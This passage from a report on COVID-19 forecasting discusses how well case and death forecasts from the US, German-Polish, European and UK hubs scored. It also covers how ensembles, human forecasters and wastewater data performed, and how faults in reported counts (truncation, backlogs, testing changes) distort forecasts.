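The ratio is also easy to measure wrongly. *Improving case fatality ratio estimates in ongoing pandemics* warns that dividing total deaths by total cases underestimates it during an outbreak, because some of the people counted as cases will die later. Dividing deaths by cases from an earlier date solves this only if the lag is right. *Predicting mortality for Covid-19 in the US using the delayed elasticity method* found that a nine-day lag fitted best in March 2020, whereas *Incidence and Death Rates from COVID-19 Are Not Always Coupled* used a 14-day lag for Germany. The shorter lag is partly to be expected in a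 fast-growing epidemic, where an unusually large share of deaths comes from recent cases.

Until the end of June 2020, deaths in the German data were 4.5% of cases from two weeks earlier. Cases then rose in July and August, but deaths did not. *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide* (2021) describes similar failures of the relationship between cases and later deaths elsewhere. Its forecasters first tried predicting deaths from lagged cases, which worked well for the United States, but they switched to extending the trend in deaths.

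The US ratio later fell. Iuliano, Brunkard and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Disease Severity and Health Care Utilization*, compared peak deaths with cases three weeks earlier. They found 16 deaths per 1,000 cases in winter 2020–21, 13 during the Delta wave and nine in the early Omicron wave. By mid-January 2022, daily cases had peaked at 386% above the Delta peak, but the highest daily average of deaths was 4% below Delta's. A forecaster who kept the Delta ratio would have predicted about 2,680 deaths a day, 44% above the actual 1,854.

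The ratio of deaths to reported cases was probably still falling, because more than a quarter of the samples sequenced in the week before Christmas were still other variants, not Omicron. Iuliano and colleagues also warn that many people were testing themselves at home. Positive tests that go unreported raise the ratio, so it may understate how much milder the average infection had become.

Hospital data avoid some of these problems, because admissions depend less on who chooses to get tested. Between winter 2020–21 and the Delta wave, deaths per case fell by 19%, but the share of hospitalized COVID-19 patients who died fell only from 12.9% to 12.3%. Under Omicron that share dropped to 7.1%, so a forecast of deaths based on hospital patients would also have been too high. Hospital data also give less warning, since patients are already seriously ill when admitted.

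### How much of the head start survives

Suppose infections have been steady and a lockdown unexpectedly halves them from tomorrow. The table shows how much too high today's forecasts would be, assuming the European delays and a forecaster who knows past infections exactly. In the last two columns, the fatality ratio also falls, at England's average pace in 2021 in one and at its fastest in the other, and the forecaster uses the latest measured value.

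| Days ahead | Cases | Deaths, f steady | Deaths, f falling 5% a week | Deaths, f falling 13% a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18% | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| 14 | 60% | 15% | 27% | 51% |
| 21 | 89% | 32% | 54% | 100% |

If the fatality ratio is steady, the error for deaths at 21 days is about the same as for cases at ten, so the delay allows deaths to be forecast about 11 days further ahead. If the ratio falls by 5% a week, this gain shrinks to between five and eight days. If it falls by 13% a week, the gain almost disappears.

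The comparison slightly understates how predictable deaths are relative to cases, because it assumes constant testing, and changes in testing also affect forecasts of cases. A forecaster can also project a steady fall in f forward, especially with data on vaccination and infections by age. Robert and colleagues' results are consistent with a partial head start for deaths. Their error for cases grew by about 24% with each added week, while the accuracy of their death forecasts was more stable. But the head start is likely to be small when a new variant arrives, because its severity becomes clear only after enough of the people who caught it have recovered or died.

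## How forecasts issued in real time scored

Deaths should be predictable further ahead than cases. The fairest test is a record of forecasts that nobody could change after seeing the outcome, which forecast hubs in the United States and Europe kept from 2020. Their death forecasts were much more accurate than a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, but their case forecasts lost much of their advantage over the baseline after the first week or two.

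### How a forecast hub works

A hub sets the targets, the deadline and the file format, and any team can take part. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US hub in early April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Hubs in Europe followed the same design. In the German and Polish hub, a week went like this:

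1. Teams could use any data published by Monday night, and had until Tuesday afternoon to submit.
2. They forecast the cases and deaths that each country would report in each of four weeks, running from Sunday to Saturday.
3. For each target they gave 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, for example, are the ends of the 95% interval.
4. The organisers added a baseline forecast of no change, with a spread taken from recent data.
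5. They combined the submissions into an ensemble, one quantile at a time. If five teams put the 97.5% quantile at 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,300 and 4,000 deaths, a median ensemble uses 1,100 and a mean ensemble uses 1,660.

The US hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most models relied on a particular assumption about these changes, usually that current trends would continue.

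Teams also joined late, skipped weeks or left out some states, which would distort a plain average of their scores. To avoid this, evaluators compare each pair of models only on the forecasts that both made, then combine the results into a relative WIS for each model. The baseline's relative WIS is 1, so a model that scores 0.8 has 20% less error.

### Deaths in the United States

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Of the 27 models other than the baseline, 18 had a relative WIS below 1. The table gives the 50-state results for the ensemble and some models whose methods or earlier forecasts are discussed above.

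| Model | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 95% interval | Outcomes inside 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| SIkJα | 0.75 | 52% | 22% |
| IHME | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Los Alamos | 0.85 | 83% | 38% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |

Most teams predicted the number of deaths better than they estimated the uncertainty of their predictions. SIkJα, for example, had a quarter less error than the baseline, but nearly half the outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals. The baseline's 95% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, and only three models did better. MechBayes almost matched the ensemble, so its good coverage in 2020 was not due to luck. The IHME entry is an epidemic model rather than the bell curve of March 2020.

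One week ahead, 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline, and the best scored 24.9 against the baseline's 35.8. Four weeks ahead, 19 models beat the baseline, and the best scored 39.9 against 70.1. The best score was 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below it at four weeks, even though every model became less accurate. Deaths can change a lot in four weeks, so the baseline, which forecasts no change, lost more accuracy than the best model did.

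For a hospital or a mortuary, the size of a forecast's error matters more than how much the forecast improves on a baseline. Across all teams, errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at 20 weeks were three to four times those at one week, mainly because they underestimated the probability of a new rise.

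Four of the seven best individual models used data beyond counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths, such as mobility data, but using extra data did not guarantee a good score. The top models included both epidemic and mostly statistical ones.

### Cases in the United States

Case forecasts did much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between late July 2020 and December 2021, again for one to four weeks ahead. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 did nationally. The abstract's statement that most case forecasts beat the baseline is not true of the state results.

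The intervals were a bigger problem. Only one model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at each of the national, state and county levels. The lowest coverage for any model was 23%. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, using weights its makers chose by hand every week. Its forecasts ended in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

Coverage fell sharply when cases grew quickly. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the next week contained the case counts of fewer than half the states. Coverage also fell below 50% while the Delta and Omicron waves were growing. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures. In the last set it published, case counts in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon, including one week ahead.

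Lopez and colleagues used estimates of R to sort the weeks into rises, peaks, declines and lows. Teams most often predicted a clear increase for weeks that turned out to be peaks. While cases were rising or falling, the baseline scored better than most teams because its intervals were wider, even though its flat central forecast was wrong in both phases. The results hardly changed when they removed weeks with revised or anomalous counts, so poor data were not the main cause of the failures.

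### One and two weeks ahead in Europe

The organisers of the German and Polish hub registered their evaluation plan in October 2020, before the first forecast, so they could not later choose a score that made the results look better. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) reports on 13 teams over ten weeks, from 12 October to 19 December. Its sequel, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), covers 15 models and twelve weeks of forecasts from January to March 2021. A hub for 32 European countries then took over, and *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) scores 29 of its models from March 2021 to March 2022.

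The table gives the median ensemble's WIS divided by the baseline's, so lower is better.

| Place and period | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 2 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, autumn 2020 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Poland, autumn 2020 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Germany, early 2021 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Poland, early 2021 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
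| 32 countries, 2021–22 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

For cases, the ensemble's lead over the baseline shrank from the first week to the second in every row, and it disappeared in Germany in autumn 2020. For deaths, the lead grew in four rows and stayed about the same in the other. Across the 32 countries, the ratio four weeks ahead was 0.78 for cases and 0.62 for deaths.

Coverage followed the same pattern. Two weeks ahead in autumn 2020, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the number of cases in seven of nine weeks in Germany and six of nine in Poland. They contained the number of deaths in seven of nine weeks in Germany and all nine in Poland. In early 2021, they contained the number of cases in ten of twelve weeks in each country and the number of deaths in all twelve. Four weeks ahead, with both periods combined, the intervals contained the number of cases in only 13 of 19 weeks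 in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. Sherratt and colleagues likewise found that the European ensemble's intervals for cases were about right one week ahead but increasingly too narrow at longer horizons, while its 95% intervals for deaths were about right at every horizon.

Individual models were less reliable than the ensemble. In Germany in autumn 2020, four of them beat the baseline for cases one week ahead, and two did so two weeks ahead. For deaths, five beat it one week ahead and six did so two weeks ahead. Across the 32 countries, the median relative WIS of individual models was 1.04, so more than half of their scores were worse than the baseline's.

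#### A harder baseline

A forecast of no change is easy to beat during steady growth, so the German and Polish hub also ran a second simple rule. It extends the latest weekly growth if the last three weekly counts all moved in the same direction, and otherwise predicts no change. The ratios below are the ensemble's WIS two weeks ahead divided by that rule's.

| Place and period | Cases | Deaths |
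|---|---|---|
| Germany, autumn 2020 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Poland, autumn 2020 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Germany, early 2021 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Poland, early 2021 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

German deaths rose almost steadily in autumn 2020, so most of the ensemble's apparent success there came from following the trend. Its lead drops from 58% to 12% when compared with the extrapolation rule for deaths. In the other three rows, its error was still less than half that of the rule, so those forecasts must have drawn on more than the latest trend, probably known cases.

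#### The first UK forecasts

The UK groups that advised SAGE had begun earlier, with 11 models from six institutions. Funk and colleagues scored their forecasts from 24 March to 14 July 2020. At two weeks ahead, almost all the models consistently beat a forecast of no change, but their advantage was less clear at one week. The combined forecasts had good coverage for deaths and hospital admissions at both horizons. They did worse for occupied beds and tended to predict too many patients in intensive care.

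These results come from a favourable period, because the epidemic shrank for most of it and a forecast of no change was bound to do badly over two weeks. The models predicted both the timing and the height of the early April peak poorly. The UK groups did not forecast reported cases.

### When growth changed quickly

Forecasts of German cases made on 19 October 2020 for the following month ranged from a return to earlier, lower levels to exponential growth. Several models correctly predicted that cases would rise, but a partial lockdown and new testing rules then caused case numbers to level off. Most models, and the ensemble, predicted too many cases in the first half of November.

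Forecasts made the opposite error in February 2021, when the Alpha variant turned a decline into a new wave. Newspapers were already reporting that this was possible, but Germany had little representative sequencing data and most of the models could handle only one variant. When one team added Alpha to its model on 1 March, its forecast went from the lowest of all to the highest.

Only one model had predicted a German upturn on 15 February. It projected each county separately and added up the results, so it may have picked up early growth in a few states. However, earlier in the decline it had also predicted upturns that did not happen. In hindsight, it is easy to credit such a model with predicting the wave. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the turning points rewards forecasters who constantly predict dramatic changes.

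Two Polish teams had a more convincing success with detailed simulations of the population. They predicted the peak in Polish cases, which came in the week ending 3 April 2021, while the ensemble forecast a continued rise. The teams said later that they had anticipated the tighter restrictions of 27 March and some seasonal slowing of transmission. Over the whole period, one of these models had 30% less error than the ensemble for Polish cases two weeks ahead, but slightly more one week ahead.

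Death forecasts were also poor at turning points. In the US waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, models generally predicted too few deaths on the way up and too many on the way down. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida during the selected waves. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. German deaths in December 2020 exceeded most forecasts because most models ignored age. Total cases had levelled off, but cases among the oldest people were still rising.

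### Why ensembles do well, and when they fail

The absolute error of an average forecast is never larger than the average absolute error of the forecasts in it. Suppose three models predict 800, 1,000 and 1,500 deaths, and 1,050 people die. Their errors are 250, 50 and 450, which average 250. The mean forecast is 1,100, which is off by only 50 because the errors above and below the outcome partly cancel. The same rule holds for the WIS if the ensemble averages the forecasts at each quantile.

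An ensemble is usually good but seldom the best. The US ensemble for deaths ranked in the top half of models for more than 75% of its forecasts, which no other model did, but it also made the single best forecast less often than any other model. It is still the better choice, because nobody knows in advance which model will come first.

Averaging forecasts has no advantage when every model misses in the same direction. If three models predict 1,400, 1,600 and 1,900 and the outcome is 1,000, their average error is 633, and so is the error of their mean. Models that all extend the current trend will miss in the same direction at every turning point. In early December 2020, when the US ensemble's four-week forecasts were at their worst, 15 of 26 models were more accurate than the ensemble.

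Averaging quantiles also doesn't widen the ensemble's intervals when the models disagree. If one model's 95% interval is 80 to 120 and another's is 180 to 220, the ensemble's is 130 to 170, which is no wider than either and overlaps neither. An ensemble of overconfident models therefore tends to be overconfident too. In the German and Polish hub, a simple time-series model with very wide intervals scored only moderately well by itself but improved the ensemble's coverage.

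A mean is also vulnerable to a single absurd forecast. The European hub used means until July 2021 and then changed to medians. When Sherratt and colleagues recomputed both for the whole year, the difference was large for deaths:

| Ensemble's score relative to the baseline | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, mean | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Cases, median | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
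| Deaths, mean | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Deaths, median | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The mean ensemble still beat its average member, as the mathematical rule guarantees, but that doesn't help much when a few members are wildly wrong. Medians can work poorly when there are few members. On 2 November 2020, for example, the median ensemble for Polish cases had nearly equal 25% and 50% quantiles, which put a quarter of the probability in a tiny range.

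Giving more weight to models with good recent scores improved ensemble forecasts little. In Germany and Poland the weights varied widely from week to week, and the weighted ensemble was no better overall. The US hub's weighted ensemble for cases did not beat the plain median. Funk and colleagues found some gain in the UK, but only for the best of many weighting schemes they tried. Teams kept changing their models, so last month's score may have come from an effectively different model.

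An ensemble cannot supply information that all its models lack. In a US project on West Nile virus, a simple historical average outperformed the ensemble and most of the individual models, according to *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*.

### Forecasts from people

Some of the best forecasts in the German and Polish hub came from people who drew their predictions in a web application. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) combined these predictions, usually from about six people per target, over 21 weeks from October 2020. Two weeks ahead, the combined forecast's WIS was 0.89 times that of an ensemble of the other teams' models for cases and 1.26 times for deaths. A renewal model that held R constant had a WIS 1.40 times the ensemble's for cases.

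Participants may have benefited from knowing about coming restrictions, but they could also consult any model, so the comparison was not purely between people and models.

For the UK follow-up, the organisers ran a public tournament from 24 May to 16 August 2021, with a first prize of £100. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that 90 people took part, but the typical participant submitted only once. They could forecast cases and deaths directly, or adjust an estimate of R and have EpiNow2 calculate them from it. The table compares their combined two-week-ahead forecasts with those of the European hub's ensemble, whose score is set to 1.

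| Method | Cases, raw counts | Cases, logarithms | Deaths, raw counts | Deaths, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Forecasts through R | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both together | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

Whether people beat the hub's ensemble for cases depends on whether the forecasts are scored on raw counts or logarithms. Cases peaked on 17 July, and forecasts made two days later were far too high. That week dominates the average on raw counts, while the earlier weeks in which the hub predicted too few cases count for more on logarithms. The differences are small and there were 13 weekly forecasts, so the result is best read as a draw. The ensemble also included the human forecasts, which would have brought the scores closer together.

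The forecasts of deaths calculated from participants' forecasts of R were clearly worse. Participants could not see the deaths that their R forecasts implied, and could not adjust the ratio of deaths to cases, which was probably changing quickly as vaccination spread, so they may have forecast deaths poorly even with a sensible view of the epidemic.

Professional experience made no consistent difference to accuracy. The combined forecasts of the 21 participants, out of 90, who described themselves as experts scored slightly better than the other participants' for cases. For deaths, they scored better on raw counts but worse on the logarithms of the counts. Combining both groups' forecasts gave a better score than using either group's alone.

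### The move to hospital admissions

By the 2024–25 season, the CDC's ensemble was forecasting weekly hospital admissions. Its score in the comparison with Google's programs is hard to interpret without a baseline, but a year later Google's revised system matched or beat the ensemble in real-time forecasting.

Forecasting admissions instead of cases does little to extend the useful horizon. Based on the CDC's delays, people enter hospital about ten to twelve days after infection, only slightly later than cases appear in the counts, so a forecast of admissions two weeks ahead also depends heavily on infections that have not happened yet. The UK's admission forecasts in 2020 had good coverage, which is encouraging, but the epidemic was shrinking at the time. Lopez and colleagues also point to accurate forecasts of hospitalizations in France that used local case counts as an input.

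### From weekly totals to daily counts

In the German, Polish and European hubs, teams submitted forecasts on a Monday, and the first target week ended that Saturday. The two-week target therefore covered days 6 to 12 after the Monday, and only the last two of those days were more than ten days ahead. The three-week target covered days 13 to 19, all more than ten days ahead, and case forecasts scored worse at three weeks than at two.

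Weekly totals also hide errors that matter for a single day. Suppose a forecaster expects cases to grow by 4% a day, but they stay flat. The forecast total for days 6 to 12 is 43% too high, while the daily forecast is 60% too high for day 12 and 73% too high for day 14. Errors within the week can also cancel out, as they can in Congdon's 20-day averages.

Reporting noise makes daily counts harder to forecast than weekly totals. If each day's count varies independently by 15%, the weekly total varies by only about 6%. The weekly reporting cycle also cancels out in the total, so a model that can't predict how many cases will be reported on a Sunday loses nothing when a hub scores weekly totals. A team whose weekly intervals have perfect coverage could therefore have poor coverage for daily counts.

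The error in a week's total cannot be larger than the sum of the seven daily errors, so a team that badly misjudged the total must have misjudged at least some of the days. The hubs' poor results for cases three and four weeks ahead are therefore evidence that daily forecasts that far ahead were inaccurate too. Their good results for deaths show that the trend was partly predictable, but not how well anyone could forecast the count for a particular day.

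Few groups published scores for single days. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes an Austrian consortium that forecast daily infections and the number of patients in hospital, but only over short horizons, because it considered accurate forecasts possible for only several days. The UK scores from 2020 are the closest match to this report's topic, since they compare forecasts with the value on a single day, seven or 14 days later. But the UK groups forecast deaths by date of death, which have almost no weekly cycle, and did not forecast reported cases, whose daily swings are harder to predict.

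## What reported counts allow a forecaster to know

Every method described so far takes its starting level and growth rate from the latest published counts. If those counts are wrong, the forecast will be too, however well the model describes transmission. Better reporting would remove some of the faults, but other limits would remain even if every infection were recorded on the day it happened.

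### Faults in the daily counts

At the start of the pandemic, England tested mainly healthcare staff and patients with an urgent clinical need. From 18 May 2020, anyone with symptoms could have a test. To estimate how many cases the earlier counts had missed, Nightingale, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *The local burden of disease during the first wave*, modelled weekly deaths in each local authority and multiplied them by the ratio of cases to deaths after testing expanded. They estimate that with community testing from the beginning, England would have confirmed between 275,000 and 420,000 cases by the end of June, a median of over 100,000 more than it did. The shape of the case curve was also misleading outside London, where deaths rose to a clear peak but confirmed cases levelled off from late March to late April, probably because of the shortage of tests as well as the lockdown.

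The share of infections that tests detected ranged from 7% in Leicester to 96% in Gloucester, with a median of 23%. The extremes call for some caution because the method attributes changes in the ratio of cases to deaths mainly to testing. Leicester also had the country's highest rate of confirmed cases. If many of those came from a late outbreak whose deaths had not happened yet, the method would exaggerate how many earlier infections tests had missed there.

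In *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) warn that analysts who don't know about a change in testing will mistake it for a change in R. If infections are level but the share detected rises from 20% to 30% over two weeks, reported cases grow by half. With a generation interval of five days, an analyst would estimate an R of 1.16 and forecast another 50% rise over the next two weeks. Cases will stay level unless testing expands again.

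Forecasters can correct for a regular weekly cycle, but the cycle changes. Krymova and colleagues show in *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide* that one appeared in Spain's case counts only in July 2020, and that the pattern in Germany and Brazil shifted over Christmas. If an authority with 1,000 cases a day starts reporting Sunday's cases on Monday, a model with the old weekday effects will show Monday's 2,000 as a doubling of cases. Krymova and colleagues also found 52 countries that published cases on fewer than 70% of days, which is less often than every weekday.

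A backlog distorts the trend twice, first when the cases are missing and again when they are added. A spreadsheet error left almost 16,000 English cases out of the counts from 25 September to 2 October 2020, and they were added to the totals for 3 and 4 October. If about the same number were missing each day, the seven-day average would have been 2,000 a day too low on 2 October and 2,300 a day too high on 9 October. The error alone would therefore have raised the average by 4,300 cases a day between those dates. Harvey, Kattuman and Thamotheram avoided the problem in *Tracking the mutant* by starting their analysis with the data published on 5 October.

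Authorities also delete cases, and some subtract them all from a single day. In the data from Johns Hopkins University, Spain's count for one day in June 2020 is negative. Suppose a country with 1,000 cases a day deletes 8,000 duplicates in one day and reports −7,000. The seven-day average falls to −143, and a model that works with logarithms cannot use negative values. Krymova and colleagues remove negative values and rescale their trend so that the cumulative total stays correct.

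### Recent days that look too low

Counts by date of test, symptoms or death are also incomplete for the latest days, because some reports are still arriving. Statisticians call this right truncation. In the example below, cases grow by 5% a day, but the health department has received only 40% of today's reports and 80% of those for three days ago.

| | Three days ago | Two days ago | Yesterday | Today |
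|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,103 | 1,158 |
| Share reported so far | 80% | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Cases reported so far | 800 | 735 | 606 | 463 |

Cases seem to be falling by 17% a day. But the share of cases reported halves over the three days, so reported cases would stay flat only if true cases doubled in that time, growing by 26% a day.

Nowcasting corrects for this by estimating what the recent counts will be once all the reports are in. In its simplest form, it works like this:

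1. Save every day's version of the data.
2. For older days, whose counts have settled, calculate what share of the final number had arrived on the same day, one day later, two days later and so on.
3. Divide each recent count by the share that usually arrives in that time.

Dividing today's 463 by 0.4 gives the correct 1,158 cases. But if laboratories were slow and only 35% of reports had arrived, the count would be 405, and dividing by 0.4 would give a nowcast of 1,013. A forecaster who compared this nowcast with the true figure for three days ago would see almost no growth, and would forecast about 1,080 cases in two weeks instead of 2,290. Using more days of data makes this mistake less likely, but reporting can slow for days, as it did in England around Christmas 2020.

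Small counts also make nowcasts unstable. When 40% of reports are in, one report more or less changes the nowcast by 2.5 cases, which is a lot in a town with ten cases a day. *Nowcasting CoVID-19 Deaths in England by Age and Region* (Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues, 2020) uses broad age groups and seven health service regions. Splitting the data helps if delays differ between groups, but it leaves fewer deaths in each group.

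The simpler option is to leave out the incomplete days, which avoids a false decline and adds only a little uncertainty. Harvey and colleagues calculate, for one set of typical values, that projecting the growth rate across a three-day gap increases its standard deviation by 14%.

### Why the last day is the least certain

Even when counts are complete, the current trend is uncertain because it must be estimated from earlier days alone, while the trend in the middle of a series can be estimated from data on both sides. Suppose daily counts scatter by 15% around steady growth, and a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the last 15 daily counts. The line's standard error is 4% in the middle of the period, 7% on the last day and 19% two weeks later, even if the growth rate never changes.

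Estimates of R have the same weakness. Gostic and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which R starts at 2, falls to 0.8 and later rises to 1.15. With every infection observed immediately and a one-day window, EpiEstim tracked both changes accurately. Noisy data need a longer window, which makes the estimates lag because EpiEstim assigns each one to the last day of its window. Gostic and colleagues recommend assigning it to the middle day instead. With a seven-day window, this leaves no estimates for the last three days, which they prefer to having misdated ones.

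The delay from infection to report also varies from person to person, so a sharp turn in infections becomes a gradual bend in cases. Analysts have to undo this blurring to date the turn. Moving the whole series back by the average delay does not remove the blur. Another common method, subtracting a random delay from each case, adds to it. If delays have a standard deviation of five days, people infected on the same day get estimated infection dates with a standard deviation of about seven days. Deconvolution estimates the series of infections that would have produced the observed counts. It recovers peaks and valleys best, but it is sensitive to errors in the assumed delays. Simple corrections work reasonably well for cases if the delays are short, but poorly for deaths, whose delays are longer and vary more.

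### A trend for more than 200 countries and territories

Krymova and colleagues had to deal with most of these faults automatically. Their dashboard, updated twice a day, covered more than 200 countries and territories. Their method, robust seasonal-trend decomposition, splits the counts into a trend, a weekly pattern and a remainder. Young and Chen's harmonic regression does the same, but the robust method also limits the influence of outliers:

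1. Remove negative counts, and fill in days on which the authority apparently failed to report.
2. Divide the series into six-week windows that start three weeks apart.
3. In each window, estimate the trend and the weekly pattern in turn, using smooth curves fitted to neighbouring days.
4. Give less weight to days that lie far from the fitted values, and repeat step 3.
5. Spread the cases from any outliers over earlier days, and estimate the trend again.
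6. Blend the overlapping windows into one trend.

The short windows allow the weekly pattern to change. The method forecasts by extending the trend's latest slope. A rising trend continues in a straight line, so 1,000 cases rising by 40 a day would become 1,560 after two weeks, compared with 1,730 if they grew by 4% a day. A falling trend declines by a constant percentage, so it never drops below zero.

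The one-week case forecasts had a lower average error than a no-change baseline in 72 of the 80 countries with fairly regular reports, but in only 42 of the 101 countries whose reports had too many gaps or outliers. Poor reporting probably explains much of the difference, although many countries in the second group also had few cases, which also makes forecasting harder.

The dashboard's forecasts stopped at seven days because new restrictions, testing policies, variants and travel can change the trend. Krymova and colleagues shared the view that only short-term projections could be expected to be reasonably accurate. They made this judgement in advance, and their own test does not show accuracy falling sharply after a week. Their two-week forecasts for European countries compared about as well with other teams' forecasts as their one-week forecasts did.

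The forecast for Ireland shows that the method can fail even within a week. On 21 October 2020, when the government decided on a lockdown, the method predicted seven more days of growth. Cases began to fall almost the next day, and by 25 October the estimate of R was clearly below one. The lockdown came too late to explain this. Infections usually take nine or ten days to appear in the reported counts, so they had probably peaked well before the forecast, but the counts did not yet show it.

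### Publication dates and specimen dates

The UK published two series of cases, one by publication date and one by the date of the swab, called the specimen date. The publication series is never revised, but it mixes tests from several days. The specimen series follows the epidemic more closely, but its latest values are incomplete and usually take about three days to settle. Harvey and colleagues fitted the dynamic Gompertz model to both series for England in early 2021, leaving out the last three days of specimen data. The table shows the average percentage errors in 14-day forecasts.

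| Forecast date | Growth per day, publication | Growth per day, specimen | Error, publication | Error, specimen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December | 5.3% | 2.0% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 January | 5.5% | 4.4% | 119% | 102% |
| 11 January | −1.3% | −2.6% | 36% | 16% |
| 18 January | −4.8% | −4.1% | 10% | 5% |
| 25 January | −7.0% | −4.5% | 25% | 6% |
| 1 February | −5.0% | −4.7% | 7% | 6% |

The specimen series had a lower 14-day error than the publication series on all six dates, even though its data were three days older. Harvey and colleagues describe the accuracy of the two series as comparable. Their growth rates sometimes differed widely. On 25 January, the publication series implied a 63% fall in cases over two weeks if the rate held, and the specimen series implied a 47% fall. Part of the specimen series' advantage may be that it is easier to predict, since each forecast was scored against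 later values of its own series. Someone forecasting the published figure would not get the full benefit.

More accurate dates did little to improve the two forecasts made on 4 January, the day before England's lockdown. Both predicted about twice as many cases as there were.

A forecaster can also combine the two series, using counts by publication date for the days when specimen data are incomplete. With data up to 18 January, a joint model estimated growth at −4.0% a day, the same as the specimen series alone. The standard error was 2.6 percentage points, so even with both series the estimate could not quite rule out that cases were still growing.

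### What other signals add

Hospital admissions are less sensitive to testing than case counts are, but Gostic and colleagues point out that admissions may depend on the supply of beds and on which age groups are being infected.

A survey that tests a random sample of the population avoids these problems, and it can also be used to estimate the reporting rate, which can't be calculated from case and death counts alone. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that about 0.25% of people in England would have tested positive in a given fortnight between 27 April and 24 May 2020, and 0.03% by the beginning of July. Surveys become imprecise when infections are this rare. In a sample of 20,000 people, 0.25% is 50 positive tests and 0.03% is six, so chance alone would make the second estimate vary by about 40%. Nightingale and colleagues used the survey to estimate the size of the epidemic,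 not to forecast it, so their results don't show how much a survey would improve a forecast.

Wastewater contains virus from infected people whether or not they get tested. Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, found that the amount of virus correlated most strongly with hospital admissions eight days later (0.86). The eight-day lead is uncertain, because the correlation with same-day admissions was only slightly lower (0.81).

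This early warning did not improve their forecasts for the next seven days. Over 68 test weeks, an ARIMA model had an average error of 4.76% without wastewater data and 5.42% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding wastewater data reduced the error of a machine-learning method, random forest, from 8.5% to 6.6%, which was still worse than ARIMA alone. There was little room for improvement because the target was a seven-day average of national admissions, which changes slowly. The forecasts also used wastewater results as if they were available immediately. If laboratories took a week to report results, an eight-day lead would shrink to one day.

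In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) had better results at a longer horizon. They forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia and its five health regions from October 2021 to December 2023. Their vector autoregression predicts admissions and wastewater data together from the last two weeks of both. They smooth the wastewater data first, and they refit the model every week to a short recent period because the link between the two series keeps changing. In surges, wastewater mostly led admissions by one or two weeks, but at other times the relationship weakened or reversed. The table gives the share of outcomes that fell inside the 95% intervals four weeks ahead.

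| Phase | ARIMA, admissions only | ARIMA with wastewater | Vector autoregression with wastewater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 43% | 44% | 66% |
| Plateau | 64% | 32% | 82% |
| Decline | 56% | 43% | 73% |

The new model's coverage in surges is 23 percentage points higher than ARIMA's, but still far below 95%. Adding the same wastewater data to ARIMA barely helped in surges and worsened coverage in the other phases, so the form of the model clearly matters. The main comparison doesn't include a similar autoregression without wastewater data, which would show how much of the gain came from those data. When Adiga and colleagues simulated reporting delays of one and two weeks, the forecasts became less accurate but still beat ARIMA.

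The benefit of wastewater data also varies by site. According to *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, one model that used wastewater to predict cases beat a naive baseline by 21% at one site and by a negligible amount at another.

### What perfect reporting would leave uncertain

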